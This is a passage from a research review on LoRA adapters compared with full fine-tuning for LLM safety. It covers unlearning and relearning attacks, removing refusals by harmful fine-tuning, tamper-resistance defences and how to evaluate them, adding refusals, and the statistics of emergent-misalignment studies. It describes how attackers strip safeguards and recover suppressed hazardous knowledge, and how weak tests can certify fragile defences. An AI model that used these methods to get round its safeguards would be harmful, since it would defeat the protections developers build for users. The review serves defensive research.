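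*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions. RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction, reduced this to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After relearning, the model scored 54.6% on the held-out questions.

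*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place and adds one shared mechanism that inhibits it, so retraining on some of the facts removes that mechanism and restores the others. The paper illustrates this with a small classifier trained to forget two groups of points, A and B. Retraining it on B raised its accuracy on A from 2% to 93%.

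They then unlearned the groups in layers, first A alone and then both. Training the model to keep B while removing A forces it to create an inhibitor for A alone. Relearning B now raised accuracy on A to only 30%, but relearning A still restored B almost completely. The same approach made RMU more robust in a language model, though training on ordinary text restored more knowledge than training on exam questions did.

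Xiao and colleagues explain the fragility through the model's activations. They split activations on the forget set into components, ordered by how much each varies between examples. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant components, and relearning reversed those changes most easily. In their simplified theory, the share of the change in component k that relearning reverses after T steps is about

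1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the component's variance and c is a constant. If enough steps have passed to reverse 95% of the change in a dominant component, a component with one hundredth of its variance has recovered only 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore designed an unlearning loss that ignores the dominant components. Combined with an existing technique, it limited the score after relearning on the cybersecurity questions to 31.6%.

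Xiao and colleagues' explanation doesn't settle whether adapters are more fragile than full fine-tuning. Adapters concentrate their change in a few directions, but the components in that explanation describe activations, not weights. A low-rank update doesn't guarantee durable unlearning. *BLADE* (2026), a low-rank unlearning method, clearly outperformed seven others on a test about fictional authors, but its results worsened after one pass of relearning.

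The narrow region of weight space that makes unlearning vulnerable to rounding may also make it vulnerable to relearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used NPO to lower a 7-billion-weight model's score on the WMDP biology questions to 26%. Retraining on 60 forget-set examples raised it to 63%, nearly the original level. When they trained the model to keep forgetting under small changes to its weights, the score still reached 55% after the same retraining.

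### Do relearning tests through an adapter agree with full retraining?

Many relearning tests use an adapter because it takes little compute to train. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), for example, retrains each unlearned model with a rank-16 adapter on the same matrices the unlearning changed. It uses one training strength throughout and claims only to rank the methods, not to measure their absolute robustness.

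Someone with a model's open weights can train any of them, not only an adapter or those matrices. Fan and colleagues think one reason RMU is fragile may be that it changes only three layers, while relearning can change all of them. So a model that passes a restricted test could still fail a broader one.

In the most direct comparison, however, retraining with LoRA recovered more of the names a model had unlearned than full fine-tuning did, and recovered them faster. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used full fine-tuning to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget ten fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. They then retrained it either with rank-8 adapters or by updating every weight, and tested whether it could again name the authors from details such as a birthplace and date of birth. The retraining data contained no questions asking for those names. Yoon and colleagues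 suggest that LoRA did better because it restricts the update to a small set of low-rank weights.

A simpler explanation is the difference in learning rates. The LoRA runs used 0.0001 and the full fine-tuning runs used 0.000002, a ratio of 50. Thinking Machines suggest a ratio of about 15 for runs this short, which should apply fairly directly here because both groups set alpha to 32. The LoRA learning rate was therefore probably about three times too high for a matched comparison. Learning rate matters a great deal in relearning. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), almost no knowledge returned when the researchers cut the learning rate tenfold.

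The experiment shows that an adapter can be enough to expose incomplete unlearning, and that a full-weight test at a low learning rate can miss it. It doesn't show that LoRA is inherently better at recovering knowledge. With both methods, questions with the same sentence structure about other authors restored the names better than questions on other subjects about the forgotten authors.

As a control, Yoon and colleagues gave the same retraining data to a model that had never been trained on the ten authors. That model produced none of the forgotten names at any of the five points they checked, up to 47 steps, so the names that returned in the unlearned models must have come from knowledge left inside them.

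Filtering the pretraining data applies the same principle to whole models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this filtering makes the safeguards of open-weight models resistant to tampering. A model that never learned the material has no suppressed knowledge to recover, although it could still learn the material from new data. Retraining filtered and unlearned models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, each method at its own best learning rate, would help distinguish recovery of suppressed knowledge from new learning.

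### What a detachable adapter shows about removal

Training an unlearning adapter and leaving it unmerged removes no knowledge from the original weights W, which never change. The model may fail every question about the forget set while the adapter is on, but turning the adapter off restores the original model exactly. Low scores therefore can't establish that anything has been removed. Abitante and colleagues present the frozen weights as an advantage because they preserve the model's other knowledge, but they also preserve the unwanted knowledge.

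Once the adapter is merged into the weights, it can no longer be switched off, but each matrix still gives the same output as before for most input directions. The merged matrix gives W'x = Wx for any input x with Ax = 0. With 4,096 inputs and a rank of 128, the highest in Abitante and colleagues' search, at least 3,968 independent input directions meet this condition.

A merged adapter could still erase information. If u is a unit vector in a layer's output space, the change −uuᵀW has rank one, and the merged matrix W − uuᵀW can no longer produce any output along u. Nobody could recover W's original output along u from the merged matrix alone. A low-rank change could therefore, in principle, destroy a fact stored only in that direction, while a full-rank change could suppress a fact without removing it. In practice, a model may store the same fact in several places, and anyone who still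 has the original weights can use those instead.

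## Do adapters remove and add refusals as full fine-tuning does?

LoRA removes a model's refusals about as thoroughly as full fine-tuning when an attacker can search for good settings for each. The two methods differ more when a developer wants to add refusals. In several models with 7 to 14 billion weights, adapters added refusals with little damage to other abilities, while full fine-tuning on the same data did much more damage. But part of that damage is refusals of harmless questions, and part may come from training the models harder than the task required.

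### Removing refusals

In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used quantized LoRA on one GPU, for under $200, to cut Llama 2-Chat 70B's refusal rate to about 1%. An adapter was enough to remove nearly all refusals, but this result doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have removed more.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of tampering with a model, including LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful data, on 21 open models of up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each pairing of model and method, they ran 40 trials with different settings and reported the most harmful result that left the model's abilities largely intact. They searched settings separately for each method, so LoRA and full fine-tuning could each use a learning rate that suited it.

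They measured harm with StrongREJECT, in which a judge model rates each answer to a harmful request. The judge decides whether the model refused, how specific the answer is and how convincing it is. With the last two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no useful content. An average of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the model answered 80% of the requests. It could have answered nearly all of them, some of them vaguely.

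Averaged over the 21 models, the score was 0.81 after LoRA and 0.82 after full fine-tuning. A method that combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts did slightly more damage, averaging 0.84. Every model, including five that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, scored above 0.74 under at least one method.

### The limit on lost ability

Hossain and colleagues accepted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5% after the attack). Without this limit, the search could pick a model that agrees to everything but can no longer do difficult tasks. When they removed it, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before the attack.

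The limit is rough. The test used 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, nearly half of the permitted drop. The limit also relies on MMLU-Pro as a proxy for every other ability, though it is a fairly good one. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

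### What the equal averages leave open

Both averages are close to the highest scores that any attack reached, which ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 across the undefended models of 7 and 8 billion weights. Comparing such high scores would probably not show whether one method removed refusals with much less training than the other.

A search for the most harmful settings shows how much damage a determined attacker could do. A company that fine-tunes a model once on harmless data isn't looking for those settings. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless data weakened refusals under both methods, but they again reported the most harmful trial, so their figures are weak evidence of which method does more accidental damage at its ordinary settings.

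However, at least one study, from 2024, found that LoRA left LLaVA models, which answer questions about images, less safe than full fine-tuning did on identical data. This is compatible with the equal averages, because two methods can reach the same extreme when someone deliberately pushes them to it and still do different amounts of damage in a single ordinary run.

The comparison is missing for larger models. Hossain and colleagues used LoRA to reach 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on the 8-billion-weight versions, but they reported no full fine-tuning at the larger sizes. Their results show that adapters can remove refusals from a 70-billion-weight model, but we can only presume that full fine-tuning would do the same.

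### Defences that expect one kind of training

Some developers try to build refusals that survive fine-tuning, and many of their defences simulate the attack during training. TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024) simulates a run of harmful fine-tuning, checks how the model behaves afterwards, and adjusts the original weights so that the model would have stayed safe. TAR resisted adapters less consistently than other kinds of training, so a developer who tested it only with full fine-tuning would have overestimated its robustness.

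The opposite mistake is possible too. According to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the designers of most such defences had adapters in mind, and the defences fall short against full fine-tuning. These are the shares of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B models answered fully after full fine-tuning on partly harmful data, averaged over five runs:

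| Defence | What it prepares the model for | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | No attack | 56.0% |
| Booster | One step of harmful training | 57.4% |
| Vaccine | Shifts in the model's activations | 72.6% |
| TAR | Several steps of harmful training | 91.2% |
| PATCHER | Hundreds of steps of full fine-tuning | 18.2% |

PATCHER is the paper's own method. It runs a long simulated attack, records the total change to the weights, δ, and then trains the model to refuse both with and without that change:

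L = α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

θ is the model's weights, L_safe is the loss on safe answers, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Simulating an attack of only 50 steps gave little protection. Even with longer simulated attacks, the benefit shrank when the attacker used unfamiliar data. In one such test, 71.4% of answers were harmful with PATCHER, compared with 76.1% with ordinary safety training. The defence seems to work best against attacks similar to the simulated ones.

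Adapters can defeat the older defences, although the table might suggest otherwise. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster and a version of TAR on three 8-billion-parameter models against LoRA with settings found by a search, and the harmfulness score reached at least 0.82 every time.

They also retested the defended Llama model released with TAR. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, a real but modest improvement. But before any attack, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the model often failed to give the letter of its answer, but a more lenient grader still scored it at only 24%. Ten percent of the 18% starting score is 1.8 points, barely more than the standard error, so chance may have disqualified some successful attacks and made TAR look more robust than it is.

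### A gentle test can pass a weak safeguard

Hossain and colleagues repeated some of these tests with a much weaker LoRA attack, which used less training and mostly harmless data. They tuned each defence against the weak attack and then tried both attacks on the defended model.

| Model and defence | Weak attack, before tuning the defence | Weak attack, after | Strong attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|
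| Qwen3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.82 or more |
| Llama-3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.82 or more |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.82 or more |

A tester who ran only the weak attack on the defended Qwen model would have judged it almost perfectly safe. The attacks in both columns train an adapter, so the gap comes from how hard the tester trained the adapter, not from the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

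A learning rate that is too low could mislead a tester in the same way. A tester who trains an adapter at the rate used for full fine-tuning may certify a safeguard that a competent attacker could remove in an afternoon.

This may partly explain why defences so often disappoint. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which Stephen Casper and others noted that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When outside teams attack, the best defences last several hundred steps.

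### Adding refusals and the "safety tax"

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Training a model to do this often weakens its refusals, so developers add a round of safety training afterwards. In 2025, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues used full fine-tuning for this extra round and found that it made the model worse at reasoning, a loss they called the *safety tax*.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether adapters could teach a model to refuse without weakening its reasoning. They took two reasoning models that DeepSeek had built on Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion weights, and trained them on harmful requests paired with short refusals. They trained all the weights in one version of each model, and only rank-4 adapters on the MLP matrices in another. To measure safety, they sent the models 310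 other harmful requests and had a classifier judge the answers. To measure reasoning, they used competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two sets of programming problems, sampling eight answers to each question.

Full fine-tuning made the models safe but clearly worse at reasoning. With adapters, the best 7-billion-parameter models matched or slightly beat the original on three of the four reasoning tests and did slightly worse on the fourth, which used science questions. Their safety score was about 0.03 lower than after full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14-billion-parameter model was about equally safe with either method and lost a little reasoning ability with the adapter.

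Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on three ordinary chat models in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained each model on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. Because full fine-tuning on safety data alone tends to damage a model, they also tried it with 12,000 general examples mixed in. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on WildJailbreak, one of their three safety tests, and scores on MMLU and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

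| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | Full, safety data | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| | Full, mixed data | 16.25% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.80% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | Full, safety data | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
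| | LoRA, safety data | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| | Full, safety data | 0.00% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| | Full, mixed data | 29.35% | 55.5% | 14.4% |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.15% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

The case for adapters is strongest in the Llama rows. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning on safety data stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but MMLU fell by one point with LoRA and by 45 points with full fine-tuning. The choice is less clear for Qwen and Mistral, because full fine-tuning on safety data stopped more jailbreaks than LoRA did.

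LoRA did not always give strong protection. Mou and colleagues also trained Qwen with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to prefer the safe one. Jailbreaks succeeded 29.4% of the time with LoRA and 16.0% with full fine-tuning, although the LoRA model again kept more of its mathematical ability.

### Lost knowledge or too many refusals?

Lost knowledge alone can't explain Llama's MMLU score of 9.3%. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. To score lower, a model has to fail to give valid answers. When Mou and colleagues read the damaged models' answers, they found that the models often refused harmless requests.

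Llama probably still had the knowledge after safety training. When general examples were mixed into the training data, the fully fine-tuned model scored 63.4%, higher than before any safety training. But that model was barely better than the original at resisting WildJailbreak, so the general examples also undid much of the safety benefit.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman had the same problem in their programming tests. The usual test software begins the model's answer with a line that introduces a program. This pushes a model that would have refused into writing code, and makes a reasoning model skip its reasoning. They removed the line, and suspect that the line explains why an earlier study found surprisingly good coding scores after full safety training.

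A safety tax measured this way therefore combines refusals of harmless questions with errors in reasoning. Both harm users but may need different remedies. Qwen's results look more like a loss of skill than a rise in refusals. After full fine-tuning on safety data, it still answered most MMLU questions correctly, but its mathematics score fell by 11 points, and mixing in general data recovered only one point.

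### Does low rank explain the difference?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman think so. They measured the *stable rank* of the change that full fine-tuning made to each weight matrix:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

where the σ's are the singular values of the change, largest first. If one direction dominates, the stable rank is close to 1. If 50 directions matter equally, it is 50. In most layers of the 14-billion-weight model it was between 40 and 100. Yet other researchers had found that refusals depend on one or a few directions in a model's activations. On this account, full fine-tuning makes many changes that refusing doesn't require, and some of them disturb the reasoning.

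Their experiments with smaller adapters fit this account. Rank 1 was enough and often best, while rank 64 gave worse reasoning and lower safety than rank 4. They got nearly the same results with rank-1 adapters on a single MLP matrix in each of the middle 16 layers, out of 48. By the method used earlier for adapter sizes, these adapters have about 303,000 trainable weights, in a model of nearly 15 billion.

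They also proved a result for a simplified linear model with an old task (reasoning) and a new one (safety). If r is the adapter's rank, r_s the rank that the new task needs and D the stable rank of the old task, the loss on the old task after LoRA is at most about

C × (r − r_s) / D

where C is the loss of a model that has lost the old task completely. With r = 8 and r_s = 1, the bound is 6% of C when D is 118.5, and 45% when D is 15.5. A complex old skill can therefore tolerate an adapter with more rank than it needs. Full fine-tuning loses the old task altogether in this model, but only because the proof lets training run until it has fitted even the faint noise in the new data. Real safety training stops after a few passes, so the theorem can't tell us how much it should forget.

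The theory predicts that adapters will work less well when the skill to be preserved is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without reasoning training, and found that LoRA no longer offered a good compromise between safety and ability. But LoRA worked well on the three models in the table above, which are also ordinary chat models. Model size or the choice of tests may explain the small model's result better than its lack of reasoning training.

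Mou and colleagues offer a related explanation, based on which input directions the weight change affects. A component σuvᵀ of the change acts only on the part of an input that lies along v, its input direction. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each change with the eight strongest of the original matrix. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety into a separate subspace, where it doesn't interfere with other abilities.

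The figure for LoRA is less remarkable than it sounds, because random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would also pass this test. By a rough calculation, their highest similarity across all the comparisons in an 8-billion-weight model would be only about 0.06. The original matrix also acts on thousands of directions besides its eight strongest. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the overlap between a safety adapter and the original weights, the gains were small and inconsistent.

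The idea that directions unlike the original ones protect old abilities is also in some tension with Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that intruder dimensions cause part of LoRA's forgetting. Both can be true, because the damage depends on how strongly ordinary text activates the new direction. Mou and colleagues have more direct evidence on this. Compared with full fine-tuning, their safety adapters changed the model's activations less on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks, even though the weight changes were larger in most layers.

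### Did full fine-tuning get a fair trial?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines' rule is to make LoRA's rate ten times higher. They also set alpha to 16, so their adapters' early changes were about a twentieth as large as that rule would give at an alpha of 32. LoRA got twice as many passes through the data, but this makes up only a little of the difference.

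The adapters still learned to refuse, so this gentle training was enough for them. But if refusing is as easy to learn as the rank-1 results suggest, full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate or for fewer steps might have taught it with less damage. The fully fine-tuned model was saved after each of five passes, which covers different training lengths but not different learning rates.

The practical advice for someone with one GPU still holds despite this objection, because training a small adapter on refusals takes little compute and usually worked in these experiments. Showing that the low rank itself protects the model would require comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same level of safety, each with its own best learning rate.

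### Keeping refusals during other training

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the geometry of weights for a different purpose. It tries to stop an adapter trained for some ordinary task from weakening refusals. The method starts with the difference V between a chat model's weight matrix and that of the base model from which its developer made it, on the assumption that this difference contains the safety training. It then roughly projects the adapter's change onto the directions in V:

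ΔW → CΔW, where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

It does this only in layers where the change and its projection point in clearly different directions, and it requires no retraining.

The method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and can correct each adapter before anyone uses it. It does not protect against someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can skip the projection. Xue and Mirzasoleiman doubt that restricting the weight change in this way would work for reasoning training, which typically needs larger changes than ordinary instruction training.

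### Is safety from a small adapter easy to lose?

As with unlearning, a user can switch off an unmerged safety adapter and get the original model back. Mou and colleagues describe safety adapters as plug-and-play patches, which is convenient for a company that runs its own model but a weakness when the weights are published.

Merging the adapter closes that route, but a second adapter of the same rank, with −B in place of B, still cancels the change exactly. No low-rank adapter could exactly reverse a change spread over 40 to 100 directions.

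But an attacker can remove refusals without exactly reversing the safety training. Many of the chat models scored for harmfulness above had safety training far more extensive than a small adapter, and LoRA removed their refusals about as well as full fine-tuning did. Spreading safety training over every weight evidently doesn't make it durable, though it may still slow an attacker down if overcoming it takes more steps.

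The experiments on adding refusals don't show whether refusals added with an adapter survive later fine-tuning as well as those added with full fine-tuning, because they mainly measured how models respond to harmful prompts soon after safety training. Mou and colleagues trained some models in three successive rounds, and the protection grew each time, but every round taught more refusals. A direct test would train two copies of a model to the same level of safety, one with an adapter and one with full fine-tuning, then fine-tune both on the same unrelated data and see which starts answering harmful requests first.

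## How can a single-GPU group check that a result is not an artefact of the adapter?

A group with one GPU can rule out most of the ways an adapter could produce a misleading result. For a model with 8 billion weights, about 18 short training runs are enough if the group does the checks in stages. It can't check against full fine-tuning, which doesn't fit on one GPU at that size. Statistical uncertainty is often a bigger problem than computing time, because the usual test has only eight questions.

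### One study and its checks

Suppose the group wants to know whether bad medical advice makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct broadly misaligned. The group uses the medical dataset described earlier, which has a matched set of good answers. It trains on 4,100 examples, the size of the training sets that Askin and colleagues used, and keeps the rest for testing.

The starting point is an ordinary LoRA adapter on all attention and MLP matrices, with rank 32 and alpha 32. The frozen weights stay in 16 bits and fit on a 24 GB card. One pass over the training data in batches of 32 takes 128 steps.

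| Check | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three learning rates | Mistaking weak training for a harmless method | Three times the runs |
| Test of the narrow task | Trusting a null result from a model that learned nothing | A short evaluation of each model |
| Harmless twin dataset | Blaming bad advice for an effect of any medical fine-tuning | Twice the runs |
| Three seeds | Mistaking one unusual run for a typical one | Three times the runs |
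| Four ranks with equal-sized updates | Generalising from one adapter size | Four times the runs |
| Merged and unmerged, 4 and 16 bits | Testing a different model from the one trained | Evaluation only |
| Full fine-tuning | Treating an effect of adapters as an effect of fine-tuning | Several GPUs at 8 billion weights |

### Did the adapter learn anything?

The learning-rate sweep comes first because the other checks depend on it. By the tenfold rule, 0.0002 is a sensible middle value, with 0.00005 and 0.0008 on either side. If the lowest or highest rate works best, the group should extend the range. It should choose the learning rate with the lowest loss on held-out medical examples, because choosing by the misalignment rate would favour whichever run happened to show the most misalignment.

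Misalignment depends on how well the model has learned its training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained adapters on several harmful datasets, mostly on Qwen models with 32 billion weights. In most cases, misalignment rose as training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one financial dataset and found none that gave much better alignment at a similar or lower loss. A small group can therefore probably skip searching over schedules, but it should plot misalignment against loss for every run.

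The group should also ask each model 200 held-out medical questions and count the harmful answers, because loss alone doesn't show whether the model has learned the harmful behaviour. If the count is barely higher than for the original model, the group can't conclude anything about the dataset from a low rate of broad misalignment.

A null result is stronger evidence when the model has clearly learned the narrow task. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, and it wrote insecure code about 21% of the time on coding prompts, against a comparison rate of 10%. Its broad misalignment rate was only 1.7%, compared with 0.5%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Because the model had learned the narrow behaviour, this is reasonable evidence that it resisted broad misalignment.

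### A twin that is really harmless

The twin dataset should have the same questions as the harmful one, with good answers of similar length. Length matters because longer safe answers produced the apparent immunity in *An Emergent Mirage*. Domingues and colleagues also trained each control with the same settings and random seed as its harmful counterpart, so neither the settings nor the seed could explain a difference between the two models.

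Fine-tuning on good answers can still cause some misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues built two training sets from the same chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Researchers who used only the downvoted set would have attributed the whole effect to bad answers. The group should therefore also test the original model, to measure how much fine-tuning changed the twin trained on good answers.

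### Ranks with equal-sized updates

With ordinary LoRA, keeping alpha at 32 for ranks 1, 8, 32 and 128 makes the early changes about equally large. Under rs-LoRA, alpha would have to shrink in proportion to 1/√r to do the same. The sizes can still drift apart later in training, so the group should measure them. For one matrix, the squared size of the change is

‖(alpha/r)BA‖² = (alpha/r)² × trace(BᵀB · AAᵀ)

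BᵀB and AAᵀ are only r × r, so the calculation takes almost no time. If the group saves the adapter every 20 steps or so, it can compare adapters of different ranks at checkpoints where the total weight change is the same size. Any remaining difference can't be due to one adapter having changed the weights more overall.

The result could still arise because a rank-1 adapter has to concentrate its whole change to a matrix in one direction. Similar results across adapter ranks also don't show that full fine-tuning would produce the same result.

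### Before and after merging

Merging can go wrong even when the group trains in 16 bits. For example, if the software merged an rs-LoRA adapter with the ordinary alpha/r multiplier, the adapter's change to the weights would be 5.7 times too small at rank 32. The quickest test is to compute the loss on the same held-out examples before and after merging. The loss involves no random sampling, so the two values should agree almost exactly.

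The group can then run the misalignment test on one harmful model and its twin, each in three forms: unmerged, merged in 16 bits, and merged in 4 bits. It should also test the original model in both precisions. At 800 answers each, these eight evaluations produce 6,400 answers and require no training. A group that trained with QLoRA should also test the unmerged adapter on its original 4-bit weights.

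### What the runs cost

Testing every combination of four ranks, three learning rates, two datasets and three seeds would take 72 runs. Askin and colleagues reported 20 to 75 minutes per run on one data-centre GPU, so the full set would take 24 to 90 GPU-hours. A judge model would also have to score 800 answers per fine-tuned model, or 57,600 in total.

Most of those runs add little, because nobody needs three seeds at a learning rate that clearly doesn't work. A staged version costs a quarter as much:

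| Stage | New runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, harmful data, three learning rates, one seed | 3 | 1 to 3.8 |
| Rank 32, best rate, both datasets, three seeds | 5 | 1.7 to 6.3 |
| Ranks 1, 8 and 128, both datasets, one seed | 6 | 2 to 7.5 |
| The rank that differs most from 32, both datasets, two more seeds | 4 | 1.3 to 5 |
| Total | 18 | 6 to 22.5 |

The second stage needs five new runs because the first stage already produced one of the six. If the narrow test fails at every learning rate, the group can stop after three runs and fix the training.

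The staged version has two weaknesses. First, it tunes the learning rate only at rank 32, and the best learning rate may be lower at rank 1. The group should therefore check the rank-1 loss before interpreting the rank-1 misalignment rate. Second, the last stage repeats a rank because its first result stood out, so that result is likely to be partly luck. The two new seeds give a fairer estimate than the average of all three.

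Three seeds are a small sample. The 95% interval for their average is

mean ± 4.30 × (standard deviation / √3)

When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on bad medical advice, three seeds gave an average misalignment rate of 24.2% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 30%, which clearly shows that the effect exists but is too wide to distinguish between two LoRA ranks with rates of 24% and 28%. With five seeds and the same standard deviation, the margin of error would fall from 6.2 points to 3.1.

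The full grid contains 36 pairs of harmful and harmless models, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two statistically significant differences even if the dataset had no effect. The group should name its main comparison before training, such as rank 32 at the learning rate with the lowest loss. If it tests the other pairs too, it should correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies this correction across every pair of models.

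### How certain is a rate of 3.4%?

Suppose a model gives 27 misaligned answers out of 800, or 3.4%. The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for small samples and for rates near zero. With no misaligned answers at all, it has zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of answers and z as 1.96, the Wilson interval is

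[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 27 out of 800, this gives about 2.3% to 4.9%. For zero out of 800, it gives 0% to 0.5%.

Both intervals assume 800 independent answers, but the standard test has eight questions with 100 answers each, and some questions produce far more misaligned answers than others. Suppose the eight questions produce 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 of the 27 misaligned answers. The eight rates have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 4.4/√8, or about 1.6 points. Treating every answer as independent gives a standard error of 0.64 points.

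The 800 answers therefore carry about as much information as 133 independent ones. Putting n = 133 into the Wilson formula widens the interval to roughly 1.4% to 8.0%. This range describes what the model might do on other questions of the same kind, so a group should use it for any claim about *broad* misalignment. A group that cares only about these eight questions can use the narrower interval.

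Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why sampling more answers doesn't solve this. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

A larger K shrinks only the second term. More questions shrink both. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated answers, expresses the loss of information as

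design effect = 1 + ρ(K − 1)

where ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are. In the example, the design effect is 6 and ρ is about 0.05. If the group instead asked 100 questions eight times each, the same ρ would give a design effect of 1.36. Those 800 answers would be worth about 590 independent ones, and the interval would narrow to 2.2% to 5.2% at no extra cost.

The group can now use larger sets than the original eight questions. Haseeb and Tahir asked 168 questions eight times each. Askin and colleagues wrote 240 prompts on 29 topics, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues collected 1,414 ordinary user questions for more statistical power. The group should still run the original eight, because most published rates come from them.

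Miller recommends a standard error that accounts for the grouping of answers, which on one reading test was three times the naive value. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that this correction also fails when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups. Resampling whole questions, which *evalci* supports, has a similar weakness with only eight questions. In the simulations, a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate did work with few groups, but asking 100 questions is easier than defending an interval based on eight.

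To compare the harmful model with its twin, the group should subtract one model's rate from the other's on each question and calculate the interval from those differences. This removes some of the noise from questions that draw strange answers from both models. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

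### Which answers count?

A misalignment rate also depends on what the researcher does with incoherent answers:

rate among all answers = rate among coherent answers × share of answers that are coherent

This can reverse a comparison. In the following hypothetical example, each model gives 800 answers:

| Model | Coherent | Misaligned | Rate, all answers | Rate, coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
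| Rank 1 | 480 | 30 | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Rank 128 | 760 | 36 | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The rank-128 model has the higher misalignment rate across all answers, but the rank-1 model has the higher rate among coherent answers. The rate across all answers measures how often a user would see a misaligned answer, while the rate among coherent answers measures how often the model is misaligned when it makes sense. A comparison across ranks needs both rates because low-rank adapters can damage coherence.

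Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the denominator for dangerous content, where refusing is the aligned response. They exclude refusals for behaviours such as deception, where a refusal gives the judge nothing to compare with the facts.

The cut-off scores also matter, and the group can test other cut-offs without running the judge again if it saves the raw scores. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) recalculated its results with misalignment thresholds from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the overall difference before and after fine-tuning remained. The group should also read a sample of answers itself. Drake and Eberstadt scored 100 by hand and agreed with their judge on every one.

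### When to rent more GPUs

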